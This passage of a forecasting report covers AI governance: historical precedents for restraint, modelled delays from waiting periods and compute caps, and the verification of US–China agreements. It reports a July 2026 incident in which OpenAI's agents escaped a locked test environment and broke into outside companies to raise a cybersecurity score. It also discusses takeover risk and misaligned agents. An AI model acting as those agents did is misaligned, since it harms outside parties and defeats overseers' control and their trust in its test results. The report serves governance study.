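| Nuclear power | Use has stayed below its potential since the 1970s | Coal and gas could do the same job, so restraint cost less |
| Human cloning | Restrained since the 1990s | Few people stood to profit from it |
| Genetic engineering of humans | Restraint on inherited changes since about 2017 | The market was small, and many scientists were themselves reluctant |
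| Cars | Spread with few early rules | Many small workshops could build a car, but few companies can train a leading AI model |
| Electricity | Spread with few early rules | Accidents were local, and engineers could learn from them |
| Computers | Spread with few early rules | Early machines took over narrow tasks, so they threatened fewer jobs at once |

The rate of restraint in these cases is 50% only because the table has three examples of each kind. If the table included every invention of the past 200 years, restraint would look rare. Restricting it to technologies that many experts considered a threat to humanity would leave very few cases, most of them weapons.

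Nuclear power is the most important precedent because so much money was at stake, but people disagree about why it stalled. If strict rules made reactors expensive, the case shows that governments will give up a valuable technology out of fear. If reactors would have been expensive anyway, market forces explain much of the stall, and the case is weak evidence of what governments would do with a profitable technology. AI that could replace expensive labour would be harder to give up than a power source that cost about as much as the alternatives.

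Governments often regulate profitable industries more strictly than rival countries do, so the common argument that a country which restricts AI will fall behind doesn't by itself rule out restraint. The officials who write the rules don't personally lose the profits, and voters may blame them for an accident. The argument is stronger for AI to the extent that governments expect AI to decide wars or make a rival many times richer.

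AI is also easier to control than most of these technologies in one way, because the largest training runs need great numbers of advanced chips from a very specific supply chain. But progress in algorithms makes it harder to control. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that this progress is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any chips outside the controls can produce more capable AI. Uranium doesn't become more powerful in this way, so controls that have worked for decades on nuclear material might work for only a few years on AI.

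Precedents may be more useful for estimating how long restraint lasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include among their precedents genetic tests sold directly to consumers, which the United States restrained only from 2013 to 2017. Restraint on human cloning has lasted about 30 years. A forecaster who uses only the famous cases will overestimate the typical delay, because people forget bans that governments soon dropped.

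### Signs of political will in 2026

Some of the precedents suggest that restraint becomes more likely after a visible accident. AI had such an accident in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and is a leading advocate of faster AI development, later said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

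OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,300.

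The letter's signatories want the means to slow AI down, but they do not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as covering tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", so someone could sign the letter and still think that the right time to slow down will never come.

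OpenAI's response as a company was also a statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said it believes frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. It gave no date or threshold, and did not promise to slow down if the government did nothing.

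Developers have a reason to avoid such promises. Each might accept slower progress if its competitors also slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers while the field continues almost as fast. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. The executives' support for pacing is therefore weak evidence that they will slow down voluntarily, but better evidence that they would tolerate a law that applied to everyone.

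Actions are better evidence than letters because they require a greater sacrifice. OpenAI gave up training time when it paused, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But both measures were temporary, each company acted alone, and neither measure obliges anyone to do the same again. A public promise to stop at a stated level of risk would be a commitment, though a company could still abandon it, and a law with penalties would be more binding.

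A bill in Congress tells a forecaster more than a general call for action because its sponsors have endorsed specific wording, but it binds nobody until it becomes law. The forecaster should therefore ask how far the bill has advanced and whether it would limit development or only require companies to publish information, since a reporting law might pass easily without delaying AI at all.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to pace development and could set up the rules quickly, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective. If so, stronger laws may depend more on political will than on preparation, and political will is the main social variable to estimate. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation. However, he thinks political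 will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents.

Open letters are a poor measure of the public will to restrain AI development, because they count only supporters. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, 50,000 people signed a call in 2025 for a moratorium on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither letter records how many people read it and disagreed.

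Surveys can also show how many people want slower AI progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinions may have changed a great deal since then, and polls of the public would be more relevant to legislation than a survey of researchers. But even public polls show only what people prefer when asked. A large majority for slower AI will have little effect on Congress if most voters care more about prices or health care.

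A forecaster can still turn such signs into a rough probability. Suppose that before July she saw a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a law substantially slowing AI would pass within two years. She then judges that a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* is three times as likely to appear in futures where such a law follows as in futures where it doesn't. Her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The factor of three is a guess, but others can see and dispute it.

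She should be careful about repeating the calculation for Altman's remark and OpenAI's statement. Altman was reacting to the July break-ins and OpenAI to the letter, which the break-ins may well have encouraged people to sign. If she treated all three as independent and gave each a factor of three, her odds would rise to 27 to 9, giving the law a 75% chance based on what may be little more than one piece of news.

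## Converting a policy into months of delay

A forecaster who gives a law a 75% chance of passing still has to estimate how long it would delay HLMI. She can do this by running a model of AI progress twice, changing only the policy, and comparing the arrival dates. Suppose SAR, the AI Futures Project's milestone for fully automated AI research, arrives in August 2027 without the law and in October 2027 with it. Under those technical assumptions, the law causes a two-month delay. Because the delay depends on the assumptions, modellers repeat the comparison many times with different ones and usually quote the median.

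In late 2026 several researchers estimated the delays from two kinds of rule. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for AI research until a set time after training it. A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to improve AI capabilities.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Most of the estimates come from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. It works as a loop:

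1. A leading company's computing power grows along a fixed path. The company divides it among experiments, AI agents that do research, and training runs.
2. Human researchers and AI agents choose experiments and write the code for them. More labour and more experiments produce better algorithms sooner, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.
3. Better algorithms and more training raise effective compute, which makes the company's best AI more capable.
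4. The more capable AI does more of the research and chooses better experiments, which speeds up step 2.

A milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the level the model requires for it. A policy doesn't change the technical parameters, such as how fast ideas get harder to find, how much extra experiments help, and how quickly AI's research taste improves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that a rule can slow development only by reducing an input, such as compute or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. A compute cap reduces everything the company does in step 1. A waiting period doesn't affect the chips, but it makes the company do step 2 with an older AI.

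Because the path of computing power is fixed, it doesn't respond to the policy either. If a cap made data centres less profitable and investors built fewer of them, the real delay would be longer than the modelled one.

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic promised

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors. The second was that the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

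*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation. Amodei wanted risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it substantially. He still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

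Anthropic has promised much less than its chief executive wants the law to require. In a commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company says that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. It calls this an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment.

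### The estimated delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effects of both waiting periods and the pretraining delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to a later event, the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of a 15% compute cap on what they call the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly improves itself.

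| Policy | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | TED-AI | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
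| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of milestone. TED-AI arrives after SAR, and superintelligence arrives later still, so a waiting period has more time to slow research before each later milestone.

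The policies also differ in scope. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would cover every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to make many small improvements without triggering it. The pretraining delay applies once, to one stage of one model's development, while a compute cap restricts experiments, research agents and training for as long as it lasts.

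The start date matters because a rule can slow only the progress that remains. If SAR would otherwise arrive in the autumn of 2027, a waiting period that began in July could slow only the last few months of progress.

None of these rules would clearly provide Amodei's extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not, since 126 days is about a third of a year. The compute cap comes closest, but Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

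### Why a 60-day wait doesn't cause a 60-day delay

While a new model waits, researchers carry on with the previous one. Gould and Bostock say the delay is small because the previous model is only slightly behind the new one. But the rule applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates.

In a hypothetical example, a company builds four generations of AI, each of which would take 12 months without AI help. Each generation doubles the speed of research. The waiting period is two months.

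| | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Generation 2 | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Generation 3 | Month 21 | Month 23 | 2 months |
| Generation 4 | Month 22.5 | Month 25.5 | 3 months |

Each wait delays the company by one month because the older AI does half as much research in those two months as the new one would have done. By generation 4 the company has waited three times, so it is three months late, even though no single wait lasted more than two. Lifland's results have a similar pattern. TED-AI is delayed by more than the length of the wait, and SAR by about that length or slightly less.

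As long as the next generation takes longer to build than the wait lasts, the cost of one wait is:

delay = length of wait × (1 − speed with the old AI / speed with the new AI)

If each generation made research only 10% faster, a two-month wait would delay progress by about five and a half days, and three waits would delay it by less than three weeks. The law is the same in both cases, so the difference between three weeks and three months comes entirely from a technical factor, how much each generation speeds up research. In August the AI Futures Project listed this as an advantage of such rules. The rules have larger effects if AI research speeds up sharply, and people who doubt that it will might accept them because they would expect little effect.

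Häggström, who calls Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate, assumes that six more generations of Claude models follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that, as one would expect if the older model does much of the new one's work during each wait.

The wording of the rule can also change the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists three choices: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks and when it starts. A company saves many checkpoints, or copies of a partly trained model, during training. If a 60-day wait started with the first checkpoint and training took another two months, the wait would be over by the time the model was finished, and the rule would delay nothing. annawang prefers a separate wait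 for each checkpoint, starting when the company files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor, and would let the company keep training the model in the meantime. Blocking further training would probably cause a longer delay, but it would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

### Pauses and catching up

A six-month pause may delay the milestone by less than six months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two possibilities. In one, progress resumes at its old speed, so the pause delays everything by its full length. In the other, the company that paused catches up with an underlying curve of progress. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

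Companies can catch up after a research pause partly because they keep receiving chips during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stops research while its computing power keeps growing. The company resumes with more compute, so it reaches later milestones faster than it would have from the same point without a pause.

A related model can put numbers on this. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress depends on how capable the current AI is and how much compute goes into research:

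pace = productivity of the current AI × (research compute)^½

Total compute doubles every six months, but because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. With the same compute, research at TED-AI is ten times as fast as at Automated Coder, the milestone for fully automated coding. Suppose the period between those two milestones would last 18 months at full speed, a figure the AI Futures Project has used as an example. A complete six-month halt to research would then have these effects:

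| When the six-month pause begins | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| At Automated Coder | 2.4 months |
| 12 months after Automated Coder | 4.4 months |
| Just before TED-AI | 6 months |
| At any time, if compute doesn't grow | 6 months |

An early pause causes little delay because the company has relatively few chips then, so it misses only a small part of the research it needs to do. A late pause leaves it with much more research to make up. The calculation assumes that the company can use all the chips it received during the pause as soon as it resumes. If it has to adapt its software to them first, the delay will be longer.

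Anthropic's pretraining delay is much weaker than this kind of pause. Its modelled effect is about a twentieth of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the model underestimates it slightly. But Lotz quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late might lose customers and its lead over its rivals even if the first dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date.

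### The effect of a compute cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate their cap with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would cut the research share by a factor of 4.3, which would roughly halve the pace under the formula from *Agreements Have a Clock*. If the cap began at Automated Coder, the 18 months to TED-AI would become about 27, a delay of nine months. The time would less than double because the company's total compute keeps growing, and the 15% it may use for research grows with it.

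The nine months are close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year, but this agreement is limited support. Their cap begins in January 2027 instead of at Automated Coder, and the 18 months and both milestones come from the AI Futures Project.

Caps and waiting periods slow different parts of the process. A cap takes effect at once, because the company loses research compute on the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two AI Futures Project researchers writing under their usernames, would ideally combine a cap, for immediate slowdown, with what they call a lag, for its longer-term benefits. A lag is a rule that AI research may only use models of at least a certain age. In the group's August simulations, a nine-month lag allowed faster progress than a set of compute limits at low capability levels but slower progress at high ones.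 The cap might therefore matter more for forecasting when AI will start to automate research, and the lag for forecasting when superintelligence will arrive.

The delay from a compute requirement also depends on what the company cuts to meet it. In August the AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. A minimum for safety research alone might cause no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that capability dates don't change if a company takes the extra safety compute from its customers, but move later if it takes the compute from capability research. To convert a 25% safety requirement into months of delay, a forecaster therefore has to assume what the company would cut.

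Such a policy can also reduce risk directly. In one of Gan's examples, safety research using compute diverted from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without postponing any capability. A forecaster should record this policy as a delay of zero, though a legislator might still want it.

### A check with a different model

Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same family of models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a model from a different family, in which time horizons (the lengths of task AI can complete) grow in proportion to compute. This proportionality follows partly from their assumption that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute.

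Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer had used the same algorithms across its family. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider this decisive, since it comes from only two families.

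The projected seven-year delay is for AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time, and it comes from slower spending, not a legal limit. AI that completes them half the time is delayed by four years, from 2029 to 2033. The 80% milestone has the longer delay because more of the progress toward it has to happen after OpenAI's compute growth slows in about 2028.

The same logic gives a rough estimate for the cap. A company that cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3 would need just over two doublings to recover it. OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate as time horizons, which doubled every seven months, so the delay would be about 15 months. This estimate leaves out the time a company needs to adjust after a sudden cut, but it is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's figure of one year.

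The two models give completely different results for a waiting period. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's main model, better or faster researchers don't speed up progress, because compute is always the bottleneck, so making a company use an older AI as its researcher would cause no delay. Their model rules out a software-only singularity, so it can't be used to test whether a waiting period would slow one. But the comparison suggests the cap's effect depends less on the choice of model than the waiting period's does.

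### Compute or labour

Whether compute or labour limits research more is a technical unknown, and it affects both rules. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a waiting period halved the amount of useful research labour, software progress would fall to 68% of its earlier rate, or to 87% if labour mattered less, with an exponent of 0.2. Under the assumption behind the 68% figure, a cap that cut the compute for experiments by a factor of 4.3 would lower progress to 52%. But AI researchers also run on that compute, and if their labour fell by the same factor, progress would drop to 23%.

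Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%, because a company whose AI makes its researchers more productive also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute. His argument depends on whether Anthropic bought more compute for this reason, and an outsider would need the company's compute records to confirm that it did.

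The cap's effect also depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. The following delays use the earlier example, with a cut from 64% to 15% and 18 months at full speed:

| If research compute quadruples, the pace becomes | Delay to TED-AI from the cap |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | Just under 6 months |
| 2 times as fast | 9 months |
| 4 times as fast | Nearly 12 months |

The AI Futures Project estimated this response partly by polling AI researchers, so it is an informed guess. In simulations with a modified version of the group's model, cutting research compute tenfold makes the rest of the takeoff about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Lifland likewise warns that his medians for the waiting period come from wide distributions, so treating the "two months" for SAR as exact would ignore much of the model's uncertainty.

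Some technical assumptions matter more than the policies. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a larger one, which AI can learn from repeated trials. The other is knowing whether a better score means the AI is more useful, which is much harder to check. In the model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both equally fast, but in February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast.

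Those 20 months are at least four times the delay to TED-AI that Lifland gives for a 60 to 90-day wait. Someone forecasting the arrival date would therefore learn more from evidence about how quickly AI learns this kind of judgement than from news that the waiting period had become law. The wait could still be worthwhile, because legislators can choose to impose it, whereas the speed of that learning is outside anyone's control.

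### If companies don't comply

The simulations assume that companies obey the rules, and they leave open whether developers abroad would also slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking a waiting period requires nearly the same records as checking a limit on compute. The auditor needs to know only which model the company is using, but the company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors, so the auditor has to account for all its chips.

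A cap also requires someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit many cases are borderline. In a fuller version of the proposal with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic auditing method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. The nine-month delay in the earlier example would then shrink to about seven months.

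Exemptions can have larger effects than cheating. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine a California bill that would introduce a compute cap and a waiting period on 1 April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the number of days in the waiting period. They estimate, quite optimistically, that it could delay progress by about a year. But the bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model below this threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow. A company could therefore do its research with a new small model and lose very little time. The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

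## Forecasting international cooperation

If Congress passes a waiting period or a compute cap, the law binds only companies in the United States. Suppose it delays the leading American company's TED-AI by five months, while a Chinese company that is three months behind keeps its pace. The Chinese company then builds the first TED-AI, and the law has delayed its arrival by three months instead of five. To forecast a longer delay, a forecaster has to estimate whether other governments will slow their developers too.

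A forecast of international cooperation has three parts: whether states will agree to slow development, whether they can verify that others comply, and how long the agreement would delay development. The first is a political question, while the second is largely technical because it depends on what inspectors and sensors can detect. The third is both, since an agreement can fail because a government leaves it or because technical progress makes its limits ineffective. Someone who says that "a treaty would never work" could mean any of these, and the evidence for each is different. It is best to estimate verification first, because governments are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't verify.

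### What inspectors could check, and how soon

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could verify each other's actions on AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build. They assume a government might spend billions of dollars to cheat.

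Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and put into use. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so most of the estimates reflect the time needed for technical research and development. They also rate each mechanism's feasibility. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle, "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advance in a year, and "low" means the project is very difficult technically or particularly intractable politically.

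| Mechanism | Rating | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI developers' staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
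| A tamper-proof monitoring device attached to each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| AI systems that refuse to help break treaties | Medium | 1–100 years, with a question mark |
| Chips that block the operations used in training | Low | 2–15 years |

Restricting the speed of connections between chips is among the most promising ways to verify limits on AI training if governments need one soon. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can run on a few dozen or a few hundred well-connected chips, and separate groups only have to send and receive text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They could check this with cameras and visits, without reading any of the developer's code. The method would fail if developers learned to train large models over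 slow connections, and researchers are making progress on that.

Re-running needs much more trust. The operator of a data centre records everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and saved copies of the model. A verifier then repeats a few short segments and checks that the results match. The checking reveals the developer's most valuable secrets to the verifier, so it has to happen in a data centre that neither side believes the other has tampered with. Re-running can't start until both the method and that data centre are ready, so a forecaster should use the later of the two dates.

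The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes also depends on a mutually verified data centre, along with special monitoring hardware. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them, so "2–5 years" is a rough guess.

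### What the assumption of political will hides

These estimates of two to five years count from when governments decide to act. A reader who counted from 2024 would have expected monitoring devices on chips between 2026 and 2029, but if governments make no serious effort until 2030, the estimate becomes 2032 to 2035. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. A forecaster would learn more about the starting date from progress on such projects than from another feasibility study.

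Political will also affects which technology is necessary. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technical solutions. If China lets American inspectors count its chips and install cameras, the two countries can start almost immediately with existing equipment. If it refuses, they may have to wait years for chips that can securely report their own location. A forecaster who assumes less political will than Scher and Thiergart may therefore need to switch to a mechanism that takes longer to become available, as well as add a few years of negotiation to their time estimates.

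The ratings are partly political, since "low" can mean either that engineers would struggle or that governments would refuse. The times assume an emergency, but many of the mechanisms need years of work that an emergency can't shorten much. If governments act only after a catastrophe, the mechanisms they need may not be ready.

Scher and Thiergart also doubt that their verification mechanisms would withstand superintelligent AI. Security experts define today's most dangerous attacks as the work of about 1,000 people over several years. With AI at the level of human experts, a government might use 100,000 AI agents instead. Verification could therefore become harder while governments are still preparing it, although AI could also help the defenders.

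### How many countries have to agree

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production now limits the growth of AI computing, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. As long as these conditions hold, an agreement between the United States and China, with the cooperation of the few other places that make chips, could cover most of the world's capacity to train dangerous AI.

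Inspectors would do better to track chips than to search for secret data centres. A government could split 100,000 chips evenly among 20 sites and train one model across all of them, perhaps at 30% extra cost. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. But all the chips would come from the same few factories.

If developers could train a dangerous system on a university's computers, an effective agreement would have to include every country with a university. The number of governments that must agree is a political variable, but it depends on how much hardware the system needs. A forecaster who thinks HLMI will need enormous data centres should therefore give an effective agreement a higher chance than one who expects it to run on modest hardware, even if they rate diplomats' abilities equally.

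### A fixed limit and improving algorithms

MIRI has drafted a treaty that relies on limits of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

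A limit on computation restricts capability less each year because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after one year what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after five years what would have taken 243 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

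Suppose the limit had begun at the end of 2023, when the largest training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that HLMI requires 1,000 times as much effective compute as that run. The limit would have cut the compute available for a training run by a factor of 50, so better algorithms alone would have had to increase effective compute 50,000-fold to reach HLMI.

| Policy | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for HLMI |
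|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 times | 3 years |
| Limit on training runs | 3 times | 9.8 years |
| Limit on training runs and restrictions on research | 1.5 times | 26.7 years |

(The growth rates in the top and bottom rows are invented.)

In this example, the limit alone delays HLMI by about 7 years, and restricting research adds another 17. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7 at once, and another sudden advance of that size would shorten the 9.8-year wait to 8 years. But researchers with fewer chips can run fewer large experiments, so algorithms might improve by less than a factor of three a year under the limit, and the wait would then be longer than 9.8 years even without a ban on research.

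Governments could instead lower the limit as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, which is less than the draft lets anyone use without approval today. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would fall below a single chip after three years. Scher and colleagues consider such intrusive monitoring undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they also want to restrict research on more capable general AI. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But as Carlsmith points out, progress in algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips.

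### How long an agreement would last

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a more permissive plan, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China, but a deal delays it to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, so 2040 is not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The group thinks an agreement could achieve the ten-year delay if the American government made consistently good decisions. Axios' *First look* reports that the group recognises how difficult the politics are and wants to recommend the right policy even if its audience probably won't listen.

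*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centres that both can audit. By the essay's estimate, the monitoring technology will take one to two years. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment.

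The plan doesn't last longer partly because three things could end the delay:

- A government could abandon the deal, as happened with nuclear agreements. The agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the American and Russian START treaties lasted for decades.
- A secret project could use the 1.5% of chips that nobody found. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.
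- Chips and algorithms could improve until academic equipment is enough to train dangerous AI, probably within a few decades.

The delay ends when the technical limits fail or a government withdraws, whichever comes first. If the limits would hold for 15 years but there is a 10% chance each year that a government withdraws, the deal has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. More secure chips would hardly improve that figure. If the yearly chance of withdrawal were 1%, the deal would probably last until the technical limits failed, and research on verification would matter much more.

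Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Both this plan and the AI Futures Project's would track chips, but Scher and colleagues would forbid work towards more capable general AI, while the AI Futures Project would make companies publish their algorithms so that outsiders can check them. On technical grounds, MIRI's halt could last longer, but governments would have to give up more.

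If a deal breaks down, it may delay superintelligence by less time than the deal lasted. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under *AI 2040* countries keep building chips while they hold back software. Computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the deal started in January 2030 and collapsed in January 2033, it would delay superintelligence by about two years rather than three.

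Forethought, a research organisation, is sympathetic to the plan in *AI 2040* but doubts that countries would enforce it. Under the plan, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If either cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres and loses its own in return. A government that discovered cheating would therefore have to accept an enormous, certain loss to prevent a disaster that might not happen, perhaps under a president who had never supported the deal. Forethought would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly, so that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous and undo less of the delay.

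*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how the countries would monitor each other but includes little about how they would make decisions. This affects how long the deal would last, because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to raise the ceiling. A forecaster should probably expect disputes over that pace to end a deal at least as often as cheating does.

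### If the United States slows down first

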